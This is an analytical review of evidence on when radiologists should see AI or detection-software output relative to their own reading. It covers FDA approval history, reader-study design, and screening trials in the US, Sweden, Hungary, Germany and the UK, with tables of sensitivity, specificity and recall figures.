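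Radiologists may also look less carefully when an AI finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked cancer cases as clear. Readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, much like the doctor in Chen and colleagues' model who stops testing once the AI has given its answer. This is a stronger argument for human-first order than anchoring alone, because a radiologist who leans too far towards the AI's answer after examining the breast still knows what is in the image, while one who never looked at the right spot has no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

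### What radiologists add to the AI's prediction

More accurate advice doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, extra information about the patient's context, or both. The AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but the contextual information did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The paper first appeared in 2023, so the AI is old, but these two mistakes don't depend on its age.

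The second mistake makes the first hard to correct. In the earlier X-ray example, a radiologist who gave the AI too little weight ended at 66%. That is too low if the AI's evidence is entirely new, but far too high if the AI has only detected what the radiologist had already seen. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help in the first case but do harm in the second. An order that only raises or lowers acceptance has the same limitation, because radiologists still wouldn't know which case they are in.

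Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. The two order experiments fit this conclusion, since in both the AI alone scored higher than the clinicians who used it. However, a hospital that records provisional judgments could also combine them with the AI's answers by formula.

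The order experiments also left out contextual information that only the clinician would have. The physicians and GPT-4 worked from the same text, and the veterinary radiologists had one image per dog with no medical history. In a clinic, a physician can notice that a patient is short of breath or remember how the patient looked a month ago. Leaving out such information probably made the experiments understate the value of an independent human judgment, and therefore of the orders that preserve one.

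Vignettes also leave out information gathering, the stage at which order might matter most. Somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which results to include, as Everett and colleagues acknowledge. A physician who reads "probable pneumonia" before meeting a patient may ask fewer questions about the heart, and then neither the physician nor the AI will have the answers. A trial in which everyone receives the same finished case can't detect this. Written cases may also overstate the AI's ability, because language models learn from text that includes many cases in the same format. Lopez and colleagues describe GPT-4o as close to its maximum possible score on these six vignettes, which leaves few wrong answers for a physician who sees the AI's answer first to accept.

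In image studies, researchers choose difficult cases or plant wrong suggestions to get enough errors to study, so the results show how much harm a wrong suggestion does but not how often one will occur in routine use. The mammography figures above imply a loss of 32 points in sensitivity on cancers that the AI misses. Suppose an AI in routine use misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists respond to its mistakes in the same way. They would miss about three more of those 10 cancers, so the AI would have to help them find at least four more of the other 90 for them to find more cancers overall. A study using an enriched set of images can't settle whether it would, partly because readers may learn to trust an AI that is almost always right and examine its rare mistakes even less carefully.

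## Reader studies of computer-aided detection in radiology

Radiologists used software that marks suspicious spots on images more than two decades before they could consult language models. Makers of this software must show regulators that it helps users, so many studies compare radiologists' readings of the same images with and without it. A few also test whether the marks should appear from the start or only after the radiologist has finished reading the image.

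### Why radiologists had to look first

In June 1998, the FDA approved the M1000 ImageChecker, a computer system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Mammograms were still on film, so the system scanned them with a laser and showed the marked images on separate monitors. The radiologist first read the film as usual, then switched on the marks and rechecked those areas of the film for anything missed.

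The FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 breast cancers US screening found, it missed another 20. In about half of those 20, radiologists had overlooked visible signs of cancer, and in the other half the signs looked benign. The manufacturer's studies suggested that the software raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. If the whole gain came from overlooked cancers, the software's marks helped radiologists catch about eight in ten of them. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the agency's approval record, describes the system as a way to minimise "observational oversights" after the radiologist has completed the initial reading.

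The FDA didn't mention anchoring in either text. Second-reader mode follows from the software's purpose, which is to catch what the radiologist missed after they have finished looking. The agency's advisers also knew that the marks would create extra work. An FDA medical officer told them that the system could mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review than radiologists would identify without it, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* records that a second mammography product, MammoReader, was approved in January 2002 with almost the same wording about the initial reading.

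### How concurrent display became an approved use

The FDA's guidance on detection software, first issued in 2012, accepts both second-reader and concurrent use and recommends a different study for each. For second-reader use, the maker can test readers before and after the marks appear, within one sitting. For concurrent use, the maker compares unaided readings with readings from a separate session in which the marks are available throughout. The approved order therefore depends largely on which order the maker chose to test.

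In 2020, the FDA moved several kinds of detection software, including mammography software, into a class where makers can seek clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. They still have to show that the product improves readers' performance when used as instructed.

*Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) noted that second-reader mode remained the usual licence condition for some time. By 2023, makers had validated most commercial products for either concurrent display or second-reader mode, according to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023). No product was licensed as a first reader, where the radiologist checks only what the AI has found. Some newer products still require the radiologist to look first. The FDA file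 for VisiRad XR, which detects nodules on chest X-rays, allows its use only after a physician's initial interpretation.

A licence doesn't guarantee that people follow the approved order. Gleeson and colleagues warn that younger radiologists on call might base their reports on the AI's results regardless of the instructions. A licence also isn't always good evidence that the software helps. Gleeson and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 AI products approved for sale in Europe that found no scientific proof of efficacy for 64 of them.

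### How a reader study works

The standard design is the *multi-reader, multi-case study*, in which a group of readers judges the same set of images under different conditions. Following the FDA guidance, a study of concurrent display would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers collect images, usually with a much higher share of disease than a clinic would see. They may also add unusually difficult cases.
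2. Experts who won't serve as readers establish the correct answer for each case, using biopsies, follow-up examinations or their own joint review.
3. The readers practise with the software and the rating scale on other images.
4. Each reader judges half of the cases unaided and the other half with the software.
5. At least four weeks later, each reader judges all the cases again with the conditions swapped.
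6. For every case, the reader makes a clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, and then rates how suspicious the image looks, perhaps from 0 to 100.
7. Researchers compare the answers with the correct ones and calculate sensitivity, specificity and the area under the ROC curve.

A reader who simply becomes more willing to call things suspicious will find more disease but also raise more false alarms, and sensitivity alone would show only the first change. The ROC curve shows both by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off on the rating scale. Greater willingness moves a reader along the same curve, while a better ability to tell disease from normal tissue raises the whole curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

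The number of readings can make these studies look more precise than they are. Sixteen readers judging 102 scans produce 1,632 readings, but if a growth is hidden behind a fold of tissue, all sixteen may miss it. The analysis therefore has to allow for chance in the choice of both cases and readers.

### What a sequential study cannot detect

In second-reader mode, the unaided and aided readings can take place in one sitting. This makes small gains easier to measure, because the reader's skill and alertness hardly change between them. But the reader then does the unaided reading, which serves as the baseline, knowing that software will follow.

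A radiologist might find 80 of 100 cancers when working without software. If she knows the software will mark suspicious areas afterward, she might search less carefully and find 74, then reach 79 with the help of the marks. A sequential study would record a gain of five cancers, although she found one fewer than she would have without the software. Her less careful first reading makes the software look better because it leaves more cancers for it to detect. If readers can only add findings at the second step, measured sensitivity can't fall from the first step to the second.

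The FDA recognises that readers may "undercall" the unaided reading. It suggests randomly selecting, for each reader, some cases that will get no software, and revealing which ones only after the first reading. Readers then have a reason to treat every first reading as final, which makes the baseline more trustworthy. But this may also make them more careful than they would be in a clinic where the software's marks always follow, in which case the study would miss carelessness that occurs there.

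To detect it, researchers need to compare the final answers from second-reader mode with unaided readings from a separate session, in which readers know that no software will follow. The FDA also accepts double reading by two clinicians as a comparison for second-reader software. This is a harder test because a second clinician also corrects oversights.

### CT colonography

Boone and colleagues report data from a study of CT colonography, in which radiologists search a CT scan of the large bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Sixteen experienced radiologists read the scans unaided, with concurrent display and in second-reader mode, in separate rounds at least a month apart. The results below cover 102 patients, 56 of whom had at least one polyp.

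| | Unaided | Concurrent display | Second-reader mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, patients with polyps | 57.5% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Specificity | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Share of all polyps found | 30.3% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| Share of polyps of 6 mm or more found | 51.0% | 54.0% | 60.1% |

Second-reader mode did slightly better than concurrent display on every measure. The unaided readings came from a separate round, so second-reader mode's gain of 6.9 points in sensitivity over them already accounts for any loss from careless first readings. In 100 patients without polyps, the radiologists would raise about 9 false alarms unaided, 12 with concurrent display and 11 in second-reader mode.

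Boone and colleagues conclude that second-reader mode is probably more accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant in second-reader mode (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.2 points) and just short of significant with concurrent display (−0.2 to 9.3), which doesn't show that the two modes differ. The gap between them was only 2.3 points, and they give no confidence interval for it. The 6-point gap for larger polyps is more interesting, but it also needs a direct test.

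They also combined sensitivity and specificity into one score, treating one extra correct detection as worth six extra false alarms. The weight came from a survey of patients and health professionals. The benefit on this score was 6.0 in second-reader mode and 3.2 with concurrent display. Patients accepted 22 extra false alarms per extra detection, so the software would look more useful in either mode if the weight reflected only their preferences.

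By contrast, in a study by Mang and colleagues (2014), which Boone and colleagues cite, seven radiologists with moderate experience improved significantly in both modes, especially with concurrent display. In a study by Iussich and colleagues (2014), radiologists did about as well when the software came first as when it came second.

Ten radiologists with no experience of CT colonography gained more from concurrent display than the experienced group did. Their sensitivity rose from 39.1% to 53.2%, while their specificity fell from 94.1% to 88.0%. They always read unaided first, so practice may explain part of the gain. They also read faster with the marks, and Boone and colleagues suspect that they paid less attention to unmarked parts of the bowel. The novices did not read in second-reader mode. Boone and colleagues estimate that they would have gained more that way, but this assumes that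 the difference between modes is the same for novices as for experts.

### Lung nodules

Comparisons for lung nodules on CT scans also conflict, and reviewers have given contradictory descriptions of one of the best-known studies, by Beyer and colleagues (2007). Radiologists in that study found about 56.5% of nodules unaided, 61.6% in one software mode and 52.9% in the other. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2021), in *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, list the 61.6% under concurrent display. But Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, describe concurrent display as the faster mode, with sensitivity no higher than in unaided reading.

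Nair and colleagues' version is more plausible because, by Li and colleagues' figures, the readings with 52.9% sensitivity took less time than unaided ones, and adding a step to a finished reading can't shorten it. If that version is right, second-reader mode raised sensitivity by about 5 points, and concurrent display lowered it by almost 4. Nair and colleagues suggest that radiologists with concurrent display may have missed more nodules because they spent less time searching. A sequential study couldn't have shown this drop in sensitivity, because it has no separate unaided session.

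Matsumoto and colleagues (2013) found that concurrent display saved time and could significantly improve sensitivity. In a 2023 review, Gleeson and colleagues describe the direct comparisons as limited and their results as varied. Several studies found concurrent display faster but very slightly less accurate.

### Marks from a radiographer

People can also make the marks. In part of the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, Nair and colleagues trained four radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, to read lung scans and mark nodules for radiologists. They compared four radiologists' readings with and without these marks, using 369 people's scans and 694 nodules.

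When given the radiographer's marks, a radiologist accepted, rejected or amended each finding and then searched for anything the radiographer had missed. Nair and colleagues call this "concurrent" reading, but it is closer to AI-first order, with the radiographer in place of the AI.

| Radiologist | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with marks | False positives per scan alone | False positives per scan with marks |
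|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.9% | 90.4% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| B | 79.8% | 98.2% | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| C | 62.2% | 84.5% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| D | 89.2% | 90.1% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Average | 77.5% | 90.8% | 0.33 | 0.60 |

There were about 1.9 nodules per scan, so the average gain in sensitivity meant finding roughly one extra nodule for every four scans. False positives rose by about the same amount. The results varied widely between radiologists. Radiologist D, who already found the most nodules, gained almost nothing, while radiologist B found nearly every nodule but also reported almost three times as many false positives. Nair and colleagues suspect that radiologists were reluctant to reject small spots that a radiographer had already marked. The radiologists rejected at most a fifth of any radiographer's findings.

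These results suggest that seeing someone else's marks first doesn't have to make a radiologist less thorough, but the comparison has weaknesses. Each radiologist read different patients' scans with and without the marks, switching methods after two months. The readings also helped define the correct answers, because a nodule counted as real if both radiologists who read the scan reported it, or if one did and an expert agreed. A nodule that everyone missed therefore didn't count against anyone, and one that a radiologist accepted from a radiographer could count against the colleague who had worked alone. We also can't tell from this study whether second-reader mode would have produced the same gain with fewer false positives, because no radiologist saw the marks after finishing a search.

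### The 2026 meta-analysis

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest summary of the nodule studies. It covers seven studies with 805 patients. Radiologists found 1.39 times as many nodules with software as without it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). This figure comes from only three of the studies, because the others didn't report the necessary counts.

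Singh and colleagues also summarise sensitivity separately for each mode:

| | Second-reader mode | Concurrent display |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 5 | 3 |
| Sensitivity without software | 21% to 73% | 64% to 72% |
| Sensitivity with software | 38% to 86% | 80% to 84% |

If the lowest figures in each column come from one study and the highest from another, the gains were practically the same in both modes, at 12 to 17 points for second-reader mode and 12 to 16 points for concurrent display. The bottom row shows that no study of concurrent display ended below 80%, but this doesn't make concurrent display more reliable, because none of those studies started below 64%.

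Different baselines also distort the ratio of 1.39. A gain of 14 percentage points, the average across the three pooled studies, is a ratio of 1.7 for readers who start at 20% and 1.2 for readers who start at 70%. This helps explain why the ratios varied so much. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 95% for the ratios and 47% for the percentage-point gains.

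The seven studies also differ in ways other than order. They were published between 2010 and 2022, and those of concurrent display used newer software on average. Readers had 1 to 25 years of experience, and the number of nodules per scan varied widely. Only Hsu and colleagues measured sensitivity in both modes, so nearly all of the comparison is between different readers looking at different scans.

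Studies of the two modes also often use different designs. Li and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of chest imaging. In the studies of concurrent display, readers judged the images in separate sessions, while in those of second-reader mode they revised their answers in one sitting. The FDA recommends pairing the modes and designs this way. With these designs, carelessness before the marks appear can inflate the reported gain in second-reader mode, while carelessness under concurrent display reduces the reported gain for that mode. A meta-analysis of such studies could therefore favour second-reader mode even if both modes led to equally good final answers.

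Singh and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals, including the one for the overall benefit, are probably too narrow because they couldn't account for the same readers judging the same cases twice. Four of the five studies that counted false positives found more with software, by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan. Singh and colleagues still suggest second-reader mode where finding as many nodules as possible matters most, but only as a hypothesis to test.

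### Detectors with fewer false marks

Much of this evidence concerns software that marked many harmless spots. Nair and colleagues put the rate for older nodule detectors at 3.7 to 4.15 false positives per scan. Deep-learning systems, which learn from large sets of example images, are generally better at distinguishing nodules from blood vessels and other normal structures, but the improvement isn't uniform. Singh and colleagues cite a 2022 report by Katase and colleagues with figures of 3.1 and 7.25 false positives per scan.

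A lower false-positive rate makes each mark more likely to be correct. In a population like the UK trial's, with 1.9 nodules per scan, a detector that finds 85% of nodules produces about 1.6 correct marks per scan. If it also produces four false marks per scan, only 29% of its marks are real nodules. With half a false mark per scan, 76% are real. Accepting marks is much less risky at the lower rate, which weakens the case for having radiologists read the scan before seeing the marks to protect them from false alarms.

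As false marks become rarer, the risk from missing marks could grow. A system that makes fewer false marks may still miss as many nodules, and radiologists who see mostly correct marks may start to treat an unmarked lung as clear, much like the mammography readers who looked less at cancers the AI had missed. This risk is still a reason to have radiologists search the scan before they see the marks.

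Order may also affect how well radiologists can work without software. Singh and colleagues worry that trainees who always see the software's marks may never learn to find nodules themselves, and suggest including some cases that trainees read before seeing the marks or entirely without them. Reader studies that last a few sessions can't measure this effect on learning.

The direct comparisons with detailed results all used older software, so they don't show which mode is better with a current detector. Researchers could find out by repeating the three-way colonography comparison with one and reporting separately how well readers do on the lesions it misses.

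## Trials and records from live screening programmes

Cancer is much rarer in live breast screening than in reader studies. Radiologists find about five cases in every 1,000 women screened, and they decide who comes back for further tests. Detection software had promising results in reader studies but disappointing results in everyday mammography.

### The first generation in everyday use

In the reader study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases. In 31 of these, the woman had passed screening and later turned out to have cancer. Radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of readings without software and 42% with it. With the software, they also recalled more healthy women (24% instead of 17%).

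That trade looks much worse when cancer is rare. Suppose 10 women in 10,000 have a cancer this hard to see. At the study's rates, the software would lead radiologists to find one more of those cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes how early enthusiasm for computer-aided detection faded after studies of real practice. One of these, by Fenton and colleagues (2007), examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which began using the ImageChecker software. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with detection software to 129,807 read without it. The table's first two columns come from Fenton and colleagues' seven facilities, and the last two come from the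 later study.

| | Before software, 1998–2002 | With software, 1998–2002 | Without software, 2003–09 | With software, 2003–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Of these, carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

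When the seven facilities started using the software, recalls rose by about three in every 100 mammograms and biopsies by a fifth, but radiologists found hardly any more cancers. Sensitivity was higher, but this could be due to chance because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. In the later study, recalls did not rise, but neither sensitivity nor specificity improved. The only significant difference among that study's measures in the table was that radiologists using the software found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts that might never have become dangerous. Overall accuracy was significantly worse with the software. The area under the ROC curve, calculated over the observed range of false-alarm rates, was 0.84 with the software and 0.88 without.

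The most worrying result is that 107 radiologists who worked both with and without software had significantly lower sensitivity with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Neither study was randomised, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have used the software on harder cases.

False marks are one likely reason for the disappointing results. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, at best, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of false marks can easily dismiss a correct one too. Missing marks may also mislead radiologists. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study by Taplin and colleagues (2006) in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions when the software had not marked them. Inexperience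 is a weaker explanation, because excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference to the results.

Radiologists may also not have followed the intended order. The FDA had approved ImageChecker for use after a completed reading, but neither study recorded when radiologists switched on the marks. If the drop in sensitivity is real and the cases were comparable, some radiologists must have searched less carefully (which can happen even in the approved order), looked at the marks early, or abandoned their own findings when the software didn't mark them.

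### How an AI joins two radiologists

US radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone, but European guidelines call for independent double reading by two breast radiologists, as Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) note in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. If either radiologist flags a mammogram, it usually goes to arbitration, often a discussion among several radiologists. Double-reading programmes therefore already record human judgments before anyone compares them, and an AI can enter the process at three points.

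In mammography screening, AI can replace one of the two radiologists as an independent second reader, act as an extra reader that sends some cases to arbitration after both radiologists have passed them, or alert a radiologist who has just called a mammogram normal. Only the alert prompts radiologists to reconsider their own answers, so it is the only human-first arrangement. In the other two, the first readers never see the AI's output.

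Comparisons of such workflows rarely isolate the effect of order, even when they are randomised. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women to test whether one radiologist using older detection software could match two radiologists. The trial varied both the number of radiologists and the use of software, so it couldn't show whether the timing of the software's marks mattered.

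### An AI as an independent reader in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD study tested an AI as an independent reader at one Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and the AI read every mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. At this stage they could see the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area.

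Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cases each combination of readers would have sent to discussion, and what followed.

| First readers | Cases flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

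Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI led to 4% more cancers being detected (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and 4% fewer recalls. The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half as many recalls.

Subtracting rows of the table gives the results for cases that only one reader flagged. The AI alone flagged 1,898 cases. After discussion, radiologists recalled 87 of these women (5%), and 19 of those recalled had cancer. The second radiologist alone flagged 1,030 cases. Radiologists recalled 160 of these women (16%), and eight of those recalled had cancer. Radiologists were therefore about three times as likely to recall a woman when the lone flag came from a colleague, although the recalls prompted by the AI were about four times as likely to reveal cancer.

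This could be advice discounting at the arbitration stage. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists leaned towards dismissing the AI's flags because they knew two human readers had found nothing suspicious. But we can't tell from the figures whether the radiologists dismissed too many. They may have picked out the few flags worth pursuing, and women who were not recalled had no further tests that could reveal a missed cancer.

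The same knowledge makes the results for the AI alone and for the AI with one radiologist less certain. Two radiologists had read every mammogram, and their readings could help reject the AI's false alarms during the discussion. A hospital that removed one or both radiologists would lose that help and might recall more healthy women than the table suggests. It might also find more cancers, because nobody could dismiss a flag on the grounds that two radiologists disagreed with it.

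ScreenTrustCAD compared combinations of readers on the same mammograms, which is fairer than comparing hospitals, but it did not randomise women or the order of judgment. No radiologist saw the AI's answer before the first reading, so we can't tell how much this blinding contributed to the results.

### An extra reader in Hungary

A Hungarian programme kept both radiologists and added an AI, first in a pilot at one centre, then in a larger pilot at several, and then in a full rollout (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*). The AI flagged cases for an additional arbitration review, and this process could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 cases than double reading.

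The last row of the Stockholm table describes a similar arrangement, in which two radiologists plus the AI found 19 more cancers than two radiologists alone, or 0.3 more per 1,000 women. The Hungarian gain was at least twice as large. The programmes had different radiologists, software and thresholds for flagging a case, any of which could explain the gap.

Sending a disputed case to an arbitrator who has not already read it may have a psychological advantage over returning it to the first reader, because nobody has to reverse their own answer. However, the arbitrator knows before looking at the image that the AI has flagged the case, so their judgment is more exposed to anchoring. The Hungarian programme was a staged introduction rather than a randomised trial, and it did not compare arbitration with returning cases to the original radiologists.

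### The safety net in Germany

The largest live test of human-first order is part of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could use either ordinary software or a viewer with an AI. A case counted towards the AI group if at least one of them submitted a report using the AI viewer.

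The viewer's "safety net" covers only the mammograms that the AI rates as most suspicious, about 1.5% of the total. It works as follows:

1. The radiologist reads the mammogram without any marks.
2. If the radiologist calls it suspicious, no alert appears.
3. If the radiologist calls it normal, an alert appears and the viewer highlights the suspicious area.
4. The radiologist looks again and either changes the answer or rejects the alert.
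5. A changed answer sends the case to a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the outcomes were:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
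| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists changed their answer after almost half of the alerts, so recording "normal" did not stop them from reconsidering. But reversing a judgment was easy in this setting. Alerts appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, each pointed to a particular place in the image, and accepting one only meant that colleagues would discuss the case. Physicians may find it harder to reverse a judgment when they have to abandon a diagnosis and start a different treatment.

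The result also suggests that order alone does not explain why the older software failed, since its marks were also meant to appear after an unaided reading. The optimistic estimate for that software was 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer, whereas PRAIM's radiologists saw about ten alerts without a cancer diagnosis for each alert with one. The counts are not strictly comparable, because one mammogram can carry several marks, but the difference is very large. Human-first order seems much more useful when the AI interrupts rarely and is often right.

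The 204 cancers, about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, are an upper limit on what the safety net added. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but any mammogram the other radiologist had flagged would have gone to the consensus conference even without the alert. Of the cancers, 142 were invasive, 61 were carcinoma in situ and one was of another type.

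Radiologists may also have missed chances to find cancers early among the 1,156 alerts they rejected, though some of those rejections will have spared healthy women a recall. The researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to check for missed cancers.

### "Normal" tags before the reading

PRAIM used AI-first order for the 59% of mammograms in the AI group that the AI tagged as "normal". Radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images, and the viewer offered a separate list of tagged cases so that they could read them quickly one after another.

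The tags also affect the safety net. All but 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group were in untagged mammograms, so a radiologist who noticed that a case had no tag had good reason to look carefully. Radiologists therefore had some help from the AI before each alert, even though the mammogram had no AI marks on it at that point.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither this tag nor a high suspicion rating. That may be a sensible use of time, because tagged cases are easier on average, but a quick look could miss the rare cancer that the AI has wrongly tagged.

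The counts for tagged mammograms allow a rough check of this, because the AI also assessed the mammograms in the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report with the AI viewer.

| Per 1,000 mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among their tagged mammograms instead of 20. If the tags caused the whole shortfall, they led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the safety net may have helped them find. The evidence that the tags caused these misses is weak because the control group found only 25 cancers in tagged mammograms, the figures don't adjust for differences between radiologists, and some control readers had seen the tags in the worklist before switching to other software.

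Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias, since radiologists may be less likely to recall a woman whose mammogram the AI has tagged as normal. In the unadjusted figures, however, radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more women with tagged mammograms.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls. But the study was not randomised, and radiologists' choices made the groups quite different.

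Some radiologists read the tagged cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a case together for much of the study, and because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same software. This switching left the control group with a larger share of the cases most likely to be cancer. The researchers learned of the habit during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

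The new analysis balances the groups by the pair of radiologists and by whether the AI had tagged the mammogram. It gives most weight to pairs who used the AI for some cases and not for others. The adjustment matters a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
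| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, radiologists recalled 16% more women in the AI group. After adjustment, they recalled 2.5% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjustment is reasonable, since the original groups were clearly not comparable, but the favourable result on recalls depends on it.

The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the adjustment works. The average difference in cancer detection was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. The small average is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to allow for a bias that could explain much of the 17.6%.

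Carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Finding carcinoma in situ early may prevent some invasive cancers, but it may also lead to unnecessary treatment. Only follow-up can show whether fewer women in the AI group develop cancer between screening rounds.

Even if the increase is entirely real, it does not measure the effect of human-first order, because the AI group had tags before the reading and alerts after it, while the control group was meant to have neither. Eisemann and colleagues argue that holding the alert back until after the first reading limits automation bias. That is a sensible reason for the design, but PRAIM did not test it, because no group saw the marks from the start.

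### Preparing for live use in the UK

The UK evidence is at an earlier stage. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The AI had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 44% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities are low partly because the researchers followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that emerged after screening. The AI flagged a quarter of the cancers that emerged between screening rounds.

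When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, detection rose by 17.7%. In Stockholm, where this replacement was part of a live workflow, the gain was 4%. The studies used different AIs and populations, but arbitration could also explain some of the gap. A simulation has to assume what arbitrators would do with cases that only the AI flagged, because nobody investigated those flags when the women were screened. In Stockholm, radiologists recalled just 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

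The researchers also ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold at which the AI flags a case. ScreenTrustCAD had a milder version of this problem. Its researchers used older images to set a threshold at which one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers, but the gain in live use was 4%. An AI that flags more cases than planned sends more disagreements to arbitration, and in a system like PRAIM's it would interrupt radiologists more often. This can change how radiologists respond to the AI even if the order of judgment stays the same.

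None of these programmes randomised when radiologists saw the AI's answer. PRAIM's viewer could support such a test. For a random half of the most suspicious mammograms, it would highlight the suspicious area as soon as the radiologist opened the images, and for the other half only after the radiologist read them as "normal". To detect careless first readings, the researchers would also need some radiologists who worked without any alerts. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised women, but it used AI to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists, so it tested a form of pre-screening.

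## AI that filters or reorders cases before people see them

The AI in the MASAI trial sorted mammograms before any radiologist opened them. A radiologist who knows how the AI sorted the cases has received its opinion first, even if no score appears on the screen. A hospital could introduce sorting without considering this effect on judgment, because sorting looks like a way to organise work rather than a form of advice. In MASAI's early results, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 14 mammograms on the high-risk list and about 1 in 1,000 of the others, so a radiologist who knows which list they are reading starts with very different expectations for each. Labels, such as the "normal" tags that Eisemann and colleagues describe, have the same effect, and so does a place at the top of a queue.

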